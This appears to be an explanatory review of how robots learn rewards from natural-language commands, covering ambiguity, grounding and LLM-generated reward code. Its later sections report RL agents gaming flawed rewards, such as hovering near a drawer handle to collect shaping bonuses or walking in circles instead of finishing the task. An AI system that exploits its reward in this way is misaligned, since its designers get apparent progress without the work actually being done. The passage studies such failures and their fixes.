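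GPT-5 does the first job, completing the command. It receives the incomplete command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain why the paths differ. If the command is "stay away" and the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the completed command is "stay away from the laptop".

GPT-4o then goes through the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person, and marks each as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The training procedure penalises a reward network that responds to irrelevant numbers:

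$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\bigr|\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the command, $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to that number. If the person's position is irrelevant but shifting it changes the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual IRL loss. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be easier, but it would permanently remove any that GPT-4o wrongly marked as irrelevant. In the experiments, deletion worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, while the penalty still improved results.

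News accounts of this work say the method needs about five times fewer demonstrations and recovers unstated preferences up to 15% better. The first figure is rounded from 4.7, which the paper gives as a maximum in one place and an average in another. It comes from a simulated comparison, using clear commands, with the language-conditioned reward learning of Fu and colleagues. The paper does claim an advantage of up to 15%, but its main measure is the win rate (how often the learned reward scores the better of two trajectories higher), not the recovery of unstated preferences.

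A separate test did use incomplete commands, either without the object ("Stay close") or without the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right completion 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, the full method's win rate was 21.4% higher than that of the older method given the incomplete commands. The test covered only six preferences, each about a single object, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions. With completed commands, GPT-4o marked fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant, but the share of relevant numbers it caught fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88.

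The researchers also had two experts give 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. When they used the learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded movements, the gap between its choices and the true best was 44.8% smaller than with the older method.

Masking can make omissions worse. If the owner says "open the middle drawer" and the language model marks the vase as irrelevant, training teaches the reward network to ignore the vase. Shah and colleagues instead assume that people don't mention the vase because it's obvious that the robot shouldn't break it. The right assumption depends on the object, so how well masking works depends on how well the language model knows what people usually want to protect.

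### When the robot should ask

When two readings of a command remain about equally likely, the robot may have to ask which one the speaker meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model list up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each.

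These probabilities are not reliable enough to use directly, since language models can give wrong answers high probabilities. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$ and collects $N$ scenarios in which the right answer is known. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's probability for the right answer. The method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets $\hat{q}$ to the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

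Suppose the model gave the right answer these probabilities in nine past scenarios: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. Each scenario's score is one minus that probability. For a failure rate of 20%, the threshold depends on the score at position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, counting from the smallest. That score is 0.60, so an option needs a probability of at least $1 - 0.60 = 0.40$ to pass. The robot is then told to "open the drawer", and the model gives the middle drawer 0.75, the top drawer 0.17 and the other options a combined 0.08. Only the middle drawer passes, so the robot opens it. If the middle and top drawers had probabilities of 0.48 and 0.44, both would pass and the robot would ask which one the speaker meant.

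With a failure rate of 10%, the position is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.15. The top drawer, at 0.17, now passes, so the robot asks in the first case too.

The options the robot keeps then include the correct one in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of cases, however poor the language model is, though a poor model leads the robot to ask more questions. This guarantee is an average over situations like those in the past scenarios, so it doesn't carry over to a different kind of home. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past task by the step with the lowest confidence. They use 400 past scenarios, which makes the threshold much more stable than nine would.

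The KnowNo paper reports that its method, tested with the language models of 2023, needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. *LBAP* (2024) calls KnowNo's method a basic baseline and combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of which actions are feasible. A robot with such an estimate would have less reason to ask about a jammed drawer.

Suppose answering a question takes the owner five seconds and correcting a wrongly opened drawer takes twenty. Asking then saves time on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 25%. If the mistake could put a metal bowl in the microwave and take three hours to put right, asking saves time once the chance is above about 0.05%. KnowNo applies one failure rate to all commands, so a setting strict enough for the microwave produces needless questions about drawers. An owner who gets too many questions may start picking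 the first option without reading, and the guarantee fails if the answers are wrong.

KnowNo is also built for choices between steps. A robot using it can ask about the bowls because both appear in its list of options. Nothing would prompt the robot to ask about the laptop if every option is some version of "bring the coffee".

### Correcting the robot as it works

People often notice that they left something out only when they see the robot do the wrong thing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes FLEX, a system that uses a remark like "don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to change the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop. The remark changes the list of features, and demonstrations set the weights.

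FLEX uses GPT-4o to make up to three changes to the features. If the existing features don't cover the remark, it first adds a new one and writes the code to compute it. It then infers the purpose of the remark and broadens the feature where appropriate, for example from laptops to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features it classifies as irrelevant, even if the objects they describe are still on the table.

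The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that only removes them from a long initial list, and a single request to GPT-4o for a new list. They tested all four on a nine-by-nine grid where the robot must avoid hazards such as a hot stove. The best possible route scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Method | Needs only adding | Needs only widening | Needs only removing | Needs all three |
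|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In separate trials of each operation, the error rates were 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for widening and 3.8% for removing. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong change.

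A second test used a simulated arm and series of five corrections. In the coffee series, the user first says "go near the bowl" by mistake, then tells the robot to protect the laptop, and then to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies right by the laptop. The robot avoids the phone because it is avoiding the laptop, so the user is satisfied, even though the reward contains nothing about phones. The problem becomes apparent only in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX kept high scores throughout the series, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

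Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX and for the add-only and remove-only methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006 against add-only, p = 0.031 against remove-only). FLEX also beat the add-only method on task performance and on avoiding unintended changes. Differences in ease of use were not significant. The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers also told them which preference to teach. The study therefore shows that FLEX can interpret ordinary people's wording, but it didn't test whether FLEX can discover what they want in their own kitchens.

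### When generalising is a misreading

The preferences in the arm experiments always covered a whole category: electronics for the coffee, flammable things for a lit candle, fragile things for a bowling ball. A robot that extended "laptop" to "electronics" was therefore right by design. In a home, the owner may want the robot to stay away from the laptop because a video call is in progress. The relevant category would then be whatever is in view of the camera, and avoiding phones and calculators would be pointless. Similarly, someone who says "leave the middle drawer shut" because the cat is asleep in it means only that drawer, and only while the cat is there.

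Widening a feature can also make a command impossible to carry out. If the robot has learned to keep coffee away from all electronics and the owner then asks for coffee at a desk full of them, it may stop short of the desk. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores differences of degree. "Stay even further away from the laptop" calls for a larger weight, but FLEX uses remarks only to choose features.

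Suppose an owner tells a robot to keep drinks away from a laptop. If the robot interprets this too narrowly, the owner will usually have to correct it again or end up with a wet phone. If it interprets the instruction too broadly, the only effect may be detours that nobody connects with a remark made weeks earlier. When the robot is unsure which objects the owner meant, it could ask, "Just the laptop, or anything electronic?" The answer would apply every time it carries a drink, so this question is a better use of the owner's patience than repeatedly asking "Which drawer?"

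## Tying words to objects, places and relations the robot can sense

After interpreting a command to mean that the middle drawer should be open, a robot still has to find that drawer and measure how far out it is. Its software lists everything in view that could be a drawer, picks the one that fits the description, works out any spatial relation from a particular point of view, and then compares that distance with a threshold.

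### From a phrase to coordinates

Many robots carry a camera that records colour and depth, the distance to the surface at each pixel. An object detector that accepts free text takes a phrase such as "drawer handle" and returns boxes around matching parts of the image. A second network marks the pixels in each box that belong to the object, and the depth readings convert these pixels into points in space. A pixel that lies $u$ columns right of the image centre, at depth $Z$, is at a distance

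$$X = \frac{uZ}{f}$$

to the right of the camera's axis, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 600$, a handle 200 pixels right of centre and 1.2 metres away is 0.4 metres to the right. The robot then uses the camera's recorded position and angle to convert this into its own coordinates. If the detector is off by three pixels, the handle moves by 6 mm. If the recorded angle is off by one degree, it moves by about 21 mm.

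The robot next has to match the description to a drawer. It can test "red" on one drawer at a time, but "middle" depends on the whole list of candidates. Suppose three drawers have handles 70, 50 and 30 cm above the floor. A towel hides the top handle, and the detector mistakes a strip of trim at 10 cm for a handle. The list still has three entries, but the middle one is now the bottom drawer. If the robot had found two or four handles, it could at least notice that none of them is in the middle.

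Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*, translate "go to the third junction" into a program that repeats "move forward until you reach a junction" three times. The robot needs no map because it counts junctions as it reaches them, but if it fails to detect one, it ends up at the fourth.

### A model shaped by the sentence

In "Put the pallet on the truck", the phrase "on the truck" is a destination, but in "Go to the pallet on the truck" it identifies a pallet. *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2011) presented a system for a robotic forklift that reflects this difference by building a new probabilistic model, called a generalized grounding graph, for each command.

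A parser first splits the command into a tree of clauses, each of which refers to an object, a place, a path or an event. The graph has one factor, or scoring term, for each clause, and the tree determines which factors share a grounding. If $\Gamma$ is a proposed set of groundings and $\phi_i$ is true when clause $c_i$ matches its grounding, the model is

$$p(\Phi \mid \text{command}, \Gamma) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \exp\left(\sum_k \mu_k\, s_k(\phi_i, c_i, \Gamma)\right)$$

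where $\Phi$ is the set of all the $\phi_i$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each feature $s_k$ combines a geometric test with a word. One feature is active when the first object rests on the second and the clause contains "on". Training on examples sets the weights $\mu_k$, and there are 147,274 features. To interpret a command, the system sets every $\phi_i$ to true and searches for the groundings that make this most probable.

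Suppose pallet A is on the truck and pallet B is on the ground. Both match the word "pallet" with probability 0.95. "On the truck" matches A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1. For "Go to the pallet on the truck", the graph multiplies these numbers, which gives A about 0.86 and B about 0.10. For "Put the pallet on the truck", the factor for "on" describes where the pallet should go, so it doesn't help identify which pallet the speaker means, and both stay at 0.95.

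A wrong parse changes the task. "Put the cup on the tray in the drawer" can mean that the cup on the tray should go in the drawer, or that the cup should go on a tray that is already in the drawer. Tellex and colleagues' system commits to one parse, and they left searching over several parses for later work.

The commands came from 45 people, who described 22 videos of a simulated forklift. On new examples, the model was right 91% of the time about whether a phrase matched a proposed object, but only 70% of the time for places. The system had a map with the location, shape and name of every object, so none of these errors came from a camera.

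In a test of the whole system, which used parses that the researchers had corrected by hand, people watched the forklift's simulated movements and judged that it had carried out 47% of the commands. This rose to 63% for the 30 commands with the highest probability, so the probability gives some indication of when to ask for confirmation. Tellex and colleagues describe many of the mistakes as partly correct, such as picking up the left tyre pallet instead of the right one. Their system outputs a plan, but the same groundings could fill the blanks in a lifted reward function. With the pallet mistake, that function would give the robot full reward every time it picked up the left pallet.

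### Matching the level of detail

People also mix commands like "take the block to the green room" with ones like "go north a little bit". Arumugam and colleagues give Cleanup World, the floor plan of coloured rooms, three levels of description. The lowest has single steps in four directions, the middle one has rooms and doors, and the highest has only rooms. For a command $c$, their network picks the level $l$ and the lifted reward function $m$ together:

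$$\hat{l}, \hat{m} = \arg\max_{l,m} \Pr(l, m \mid c)$$

The planner then solves the task at that level. In cross-validation on 3,047 commands from Mechanical Turk, the best network chose the right level 95.91% of the time and the right reward function 80.46% of the time. IBM Model 2, the translation model that MacGlashan and colleagues used, chose the right reward function 27.26% of the time. A network that ignored word order still identified the level in 93.51% of cases but the reward function in only 36.05%. Word order is evidently much more important for identifying the task than for identifying how detailed the command is.

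Using the wrong level greatly reduces accuracy. A network trained only on the highest-level commands correctly interpreted 87.91% of new commands at that level, but only 14.19% of those at the lowest level.

The hierarchy also reduces planning time. In an enlarged world with $2^{18}$ states, the robot started moving within a second on 90% of the tasks, while a planner without the hierarchy took more than 20 seconds on half of them. Some of the gain came from a distance estimate that the ordinary planner could not use on tasks with several parts. In the smaller original world, the hierarchical planner was slower in 23% of cases, but always by less than two seconds. These times include only commands that the network interpreted correctly.

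The 80% figure measures the network's language understanding, because every room in this world has its own colour and a lookup table is enough to find the right one. A lookup table wouldn't be enough in a kitchen with two cabinets, where "the middle drawer" could mean either of two drawers. *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) extends the work by predicting the parts of a reward function separately. In the paper's example, a robot that has learned to take silverware to the kitchen, and knows the names of the other rooms, should also be able to take it to the dining room.

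### Whose left?

For a relation like "left of", the software needs a direction. If $u$ is a unit vector pointing left, an object at $o$ is to the left of a landmark at $l$ when

$$(o - l)\cdot u > 0$$

The vector $u$ can come from the speaker, the robot or the landmark itself, as with the left door of a car. When the robot and the speaker face each other across a kitchen counter, their vectors point in opposite directions, so the test gives opposite results. "Middle" avoids this problem because the middle of three drawers is the same from either side.

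In the control language used by Matuszek and colleagues, "left" always means the robot's left. The forklift system computes its features in four directions relative to the robot's heading at the start of the movement, at the end and on average. It learns from examples which features predict people's words. None of these frames of reference uses the speaker's position. Tellex and colleagues report that the model often failed on places that depend on such a frame, such as "just to the right of the furthest skid of tires", where the robot would need to know which way the tyres face.

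People don't agree on a frame of reference either. In the videos that Arumugam and colleagues showed, the robot faced south, but some people called this direction north because it was straight ahead for the robot. The trained network classified 31.25% of the "north" commands as south and 15% of the "east" commands as west. More data of the same kind would not fix this, since the same word labels opposite movements. The robot needs to know which convention the speaker follows, and could find out by asking "the drawer on my left?" before it moves.

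### Code that calls a detector

Language models can replace the lookup table with a program that searches the camera image. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write Python code that calls a detector by name, for example to find the handle of the top drawer. The detector returns the object's centre, the space it occupies and the direction its surface faces. The code then writes values into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells that covers the robot's workspace. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", cells near the handle get high values and cells near the vase get low ones. A path's score is the sum of the values along it, and the robot plans a new path five times a second.

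On five real tasks, VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 24% for a language model that could only call simple movements. When told to close the top or bottom drawer, it succeeded in all 10 trials without interference and in 7 of 10 when the experimenters interfered, for example by pulling the drawer open again.

In a simulated test with a three-drawer cabinet, VoxPoser pushed the correct drawer shut 80% of the time when the command used "topmost" or "second to the bottom", phrases that could appear in GPT-4's example prompts. It did equally well with "bottommost" and "second to the top", which could not appear there, although both "second" phrases refer to the middle drawer. Pushing a drawer shut is also easier than finding and pulling its handle.

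The results for relations were less clear. On commands like "move to the left of the blue block", success fell from 90% to 55% when the test used new relations, such as "right of", and new block colours. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the colours changed along with the relations. On another task, dropping a block at a named position, success rose from 60% to 100% after a similar change.

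Most of VoxPoser's errors in the real world came from perception. Huang and colleagues found the detector less reliable for parts of objects, which matters when the robot has to find a drawer handle. Another problem arises when the score tracks the gripper instead of the drawer, because a gripper that slips off the handle and moves outwards alone gets the same score as one that pulls the drawer with it.

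A successor, *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), can score the object directly. Vision software divides everything in the image into regions and puts a numbered point on each. GPT-4o receives the numbered image and the command, and writes cost functions over the points' positions in space. Each function represents a condition, which the robot has met when the cost is zero or less. Some conditions must hold at the end of a stage, such as a teapot's spout being above the cup, and others throughout it, such as the teapot staying upright.

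The instructions to GPT-4o forbid any mention of the gripper's position except when grasping, so the cost for pulling a drawer must use points on the furniture. If the gripper slips off, the handle stays where it is and the cost stays above zero.

Over seven real-world tasks with 10 trials each, ReKep succeeded 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% when people wrote the conditions. The gap of 24 percentage points is a rough measure of how much choosing the points and relations automatically lowers the success rate. Huang and colleagues traced the largest share of failures to the software that tracks the points, because objects and arms kept blocking the cameras' view. Many other failures happened because points were missing or GPT-4o chose the wrong one. Newer models should choose the right point more often, but they won't stop objects and arms from blocking the cameras.

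ReKep also removes some points that lie within 8 cm of each other. On a cabinet with drawer handles 7 cm apart, the middle handle might not get a number, leaving GPT-4o with only wrong points to choose from.

### When a drawer counts as open

"Open" is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a drawer can travel 36 cm and the designer counts it as open at 15% of that, or 5.4 cm. The drawer has clearly moved, but most people couldn't get a hand in to take out a spoon. If the robot gets its reward at 5.4 cm and the attempt ends there, it has no reason to pull further. The threshold should therefore depend on what the owner wants the drawer for.

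The distance also needs a starting point. A ReKep cost function receives only the present positions of the points, so it can't compare the handle with where it was before. It needs a second point on the cabinet's frame:

$$f = 0.054 + h - n \cdot (k_{\text{handle}} - k_{\text{frame}})$$

Here distances are in metres, $n$ is a unit vector pointing straight out of the cabinet, and $h$ is how far the handle sticks out when the drawer is shut. If $h$ is 30 mm and the code leaves it out, the drawer counts as open after only 24 mm. Using a point on the frame also cancels most of the error from a wrongly recorded camera angle, because that error shifts both points by nearly the same amount.

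Random errors can cause a false reward if the robot is rewarded on the first positive reading. Suppose the drawer stops at 44 mm and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A single reading has about a 2.3% chance of reaching 54 mm. At 20 readings a second, the chance that at least one does so within five seconds is about 90% if the errors are independent, so the robot would probably be rewarded for this drawer. Averaging 10 readings at a time, as ReKep's tracker does, cuts the standard deviation to 1.6 mm and makes such an error very unlikely.

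VoxPoser measured a drawer's range instead of guessing it. Told to open the drawer "precisely by half", it opened the drawer fully, recorded how far the handle had moved, and pushed the drawer back to the midpoint.

### What each error does to the reward

| Error | Effect on the reward | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | Pays for opening the bottom drawer and gives 0 for the middle one | The outline of the chosen drawer, drawn on the camera image before the robot moves |
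| Wrong frame | Pays for the drawer on the opposite side, but only when the speaker and robot face different ways | The direction the software uses for "left", with the speaker standing on each side of the robot |
| Threshold too low | Pays for a drawer that is barely open | The real gap, measured with a ruler at the moment the reward arrives |
| Threshold too high | Never pays, if the drawer can't travel that far | The reward with the drawer pulled out fully by hand |
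| Object not seen | Depends on what the code does with an empty result | The detector's full list of candidates, with the object visible and then covered |

If the reward function tracks the wrong drawer, training can look like a complete success. A threshold that is too high keeps the reward at 0 throughout training, which a developer could easily mistake for a failure to learn. Before training, the developer can distinguish these cases in a few minutes by opening each drawer by hand and checking the reward.

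It is harder to notice when the robot fails to detect an object. If the code treats an undetected drawer as closed, the robot gets no reward for opening it, and someone will probably investigate. If the code keeps using the drawer's last known position, the robot's actions no longer affect the reward. A detector that always returns its best match may return a cupboard door instead, which ties the word "drawer" to the wrong object.

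A robot can fail to detect an object it should avoid and still appear to complete its task correctly. VoxPoser's map of places to avoid starts with a value of 0 in every cell, and the code adds a penalty around the vase only if the detector finds it. If the detector misses the vase, a path through it scores as well as one around it, and the robot may still open the right drawer. The developer therefore has to check both that the drawer is open and that the map has a penalty where the vase stands.

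ReKep can only put points on objects that are visible in its first image. Given the command "take the spoon out of the middle drawer", it can't put a point on the spoon while the drawer is shut. The robot would have to open the drawer, take a new picture and have GPT-4o write the remaining conditions.

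## Having a language model write the reward as code

A large language model can write a whole reward function as a short program. The developer gives the model the command and a list of variables the program may read, such as the gripper's position and how far each drawer is open. A planner or learning algorithm then uses the program, and the model revises the program after receiving the results. VoxPoser and ReKep similarly use generated code to score paths and positions.

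For "open the middle drawer", a first draft might look like this:

```python
def reward(gripper, handle, joint_pos):
    near = distance(gripper, handle) < 0.05
    opened = joint_pos[1] > 0.20
    return 0.5 * near + 50 * opened
```

Here `joint_pos` lists the position, in metres, of each moving part of the cabinet. The program gives a reward of 0.5 for every step in which the gripper is within 5 cm of the handle, and 50 when the drawer is more than 20 cm out, which also ends the episode. A robot that has never opened a drawer gets nothing from the second term, so the first gives it a reward to learn from. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called reward shaping.

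People find reward programs hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

### Describing the motion first

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, split the work into two steps, both done by GPT-4. In the first, GPT-4 describes the motion by filling in an English template. One line of the template for a robot hand says that the palm should move close to an object, which GPT-4 picks from a list. In the second step, GPT-4 translates the description into calls to a fixed set of functions, each of which adds one term to the reward:

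$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target, $\psi_i$ contains the target, $n_i$ turns the difference into a cost of zero or more, and $w_i$ is a weight. With the paper's default weights and squared differences, the reward for opening a drawer is

$$R = -5\,\lVert p_{\text{palm}} - p_{\text{handle}}\rVert^2 - 10\,(q-1)^2$$

where $q$ is 0 when the drawer is shut and 1 when it is fully open. With the palm 40 cm from the handle and the drawer shut, the reward is −10.8 per step. It rises to −10 when the palm reaches the handle and to 0 when the drawer is open.

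A controller called MuJoCo MPC then simulates short action sequences, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. The robot needs no training, so a user can watch the result and correct it straight away.

When the researchers left out the motion description, GPT-4 often wrote the drawer term but omitted the term for moving the hand to the handle. If the hand starts too far away to move the drawer within one short sequence, every sequence has the same score and the controller has no basis for choosing among them.

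Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, they generated 10 programs and ran each one 50 times. They report that the system reliably solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, which could only combine ready-made movements. One task was to open a drawer, but the scene had only one drawer, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have chosen the middle drawer of three.

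The fixed functions make the output more predictable but less expressive. People have to write a new template for each type of robot. The reward also can't change over time, so a command like "open the drawer, then close it" needs a way to track stages, such as a reward machine.

### Searching over reward programs

In Text2Reward, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), the language model writes Python code without the template, using the command and a compact description of the environment. People can then comment on the resulting behaviour. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Text2Reward achieved success rates above 94% on new locomotion tasks.

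Eureka automates the revision too. GPT-4 receives a one-line task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and actions. It writes 16 reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. The system then gives GPT-4 the best program with statistics from its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Each run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues do five runs per task, so a single task can take 400 programs. Su and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, so writing the programs would cost at most about $40. Training the policies probably costs more.

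The statistics list the value of each reward term at several points in training, along with the success rate. If the bonus for being near the handle reaches its maximum while the success rate stays at zero, GPT-4 can identify which term to change. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the success score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Their headline result is that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, because they report in the results section that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The comparison was otherwise fairly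 strict on Eureka, since both kinds of reward used training settings tuned for the human ones.

### What the search selects on

Eureka ranks its reward programs by a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the benchmark. For the task described as "To open the cabinet door", a person chose the variable `cabinet_pos` and a threshold of 0.39, and the fitness function is 1 if the variable is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

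Suppose the command is to open the middle drawer, and GPT-4 writes 15 programs that reward this and one that mistakenly rewards opening the top drawer. If the fitness function measures the top drawer, the search selects the mistaken program and bases the next round on it. The search therefore corrects GPT-4's misreading of a command only if the fitness function is right, and it can replace a correct reading with an incorrect one otherwise.

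A task's description can easily fail to match its fitness function, as two tasks in the benchmark show. The descriptions of DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward both ask for an open door to be closed, but the paper lists a fitness function that requires a door-handle distance above 0.5 for the first and below 0.5 for the second. Unless the variable means different things in the two tasks, at least one function contradicts its description.

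Eureka automates reward shaping but keeps a hand-written test of success, so it only partly supports Su and colleagues' argument that language models are making hand-designed rewards obsolete. Such a test is usually much easier to write than a full reward, and for a simple command it may be one line. If the command involves a drawer, the test also determines which drawer counts.

### When waiting pays

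The draft program for the middle drawer has the same flaw as the earlier bonus for touching the handle. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps, the gripper reaches the handle on the first step, and there is no discounting. A robot that opens the drawer at step 40 earns $40 \times 0.5 + 50 = 70$, while one that hovers by the handle for all 200 steps earns 100.

A larger bonus for opening the drawer doesn't solve the problem. With a bonus of 100, a robot that opens the drawer at step 40 gets a total reward of 120, which is more than it would get by only hovering. But it would get 200 by hovering for 199 steps and opening the drawer on the last one, because each step of delay adds 0.5 regardless of the size of the bonus.

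In practice, generated reward code can let an agent collect reward without completing the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent in a grid world must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

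### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher when the robot is closer to finishing. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so the robot gains reward when the potential rises and loses it again when the potential falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions are

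$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and their order stays the same.

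In the drawer example, let the potential be 0.5 when the gripper is near the handle and 0 everywhere else, including at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the hovering robot receives 0.5 when it arrives, nothing for the next 198 steps, and −0.5 when time runs out, for a total of 0. The robot that opens the drawer at step 40 also gains and loses 0.5, but it receives 50 for opening the drawer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot loses 0.005 for each step it hovers. A potential that rises steadily as the gripper approaches the handle and the drawer slides out would give the robot more frequent feedback with the same guarantee.

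The guarantee has conditions that generated code can easily break. First, the shaping must use the same $\gamma$ as the learning algorithm. A program that leaves out $\gamma$ and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward gives an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 50 near the handle, the extra reward is 0.5 per step, the same as the bonus in the flawed draft.

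The potential must also return to 0 no matter how the episode ends. Suppose it is 60 near the handle, and the code resets it when the drawer opens but not when time runs out. Without discounting, a robot that hovers near the handle until time runs out earns 60, while one that opens the drawer earns $60 - 60 + 50 = 50$.

Finally, all the intermediate rewards must have this form. Wang and colleagues point out that the programs in their study don't meet the requirement, because they may leave out the discount or add penalties for standing still.

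Even when the conditions hold, the theorem applies only to the best policy, and a learning algorithm may stop at a worse one. Shaping also doesn't correct errors in the main reward. If the program mistakenly gives a reward of 50 for opening the top drawer, the best policy is still to open the top drawer. If instead the potential mistakenly measures the distance to the top drawer's handle, learning may be slower, but the best policy is still to open the drawer that earns the 50. This is a good reason to keep the meaning of the command in the main reward and use the potential only to guide learning.

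In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o split a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and write a function that measures overall progress. This function serves as the potential for reward shaping, and a separate bonus rewards success. On two difficult simulated tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, the method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while Text2Reward and the paper's other baselines stayed below 15%. Some of the gain may come from giving the policy a description of its current subtask as input.

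### How generated rewards fail

Wang and colleagues sorted the faults in generated rewards into three classes. In the first, reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. In the second, the model gets the environment or its programming interface wrong, for example by using the wrong number for an action. The third and rarest is reward shaping too weak to guide the agent.

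Their repair method trains a policy briefly, checks the results against simple rules, and sends the program back to the language model with a warning. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, for example, the warning says that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and allowed up to three revisions. These are the average success rates over 10 training runs on three of the grid-world tasks:

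| Reward | Cross a room with lava | Key, door, goal | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's own reward | 64.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First generated program | 38.2% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| After revision | 54.4% | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 63.1% | 100.0% | 29.2% |

In the lava room, the agent did worse with the generated rewards than with no shaping. It could already learn from the task's own reward, so shaping could add little and could still mislead it.

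Most of the improvement on the other two tasks seems to have come from telling the model about common mistakes. When the revision prompt contained only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. Adding a general list of mistakes, without a warning about the particular program, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

The researchers then gave three models the list of mistakes and a complete description of the interface from the start, and none of the models misused the interface. Claude Opus 5's first programs averaged 91.1% on the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor, and revision raised both to 99.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 62.7% to 77.9% in the corridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A stronger model and a better prompt therefore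 make a good first program more likely, but Opus 5's averages before revision show that some of its first programs still trained poor policies.

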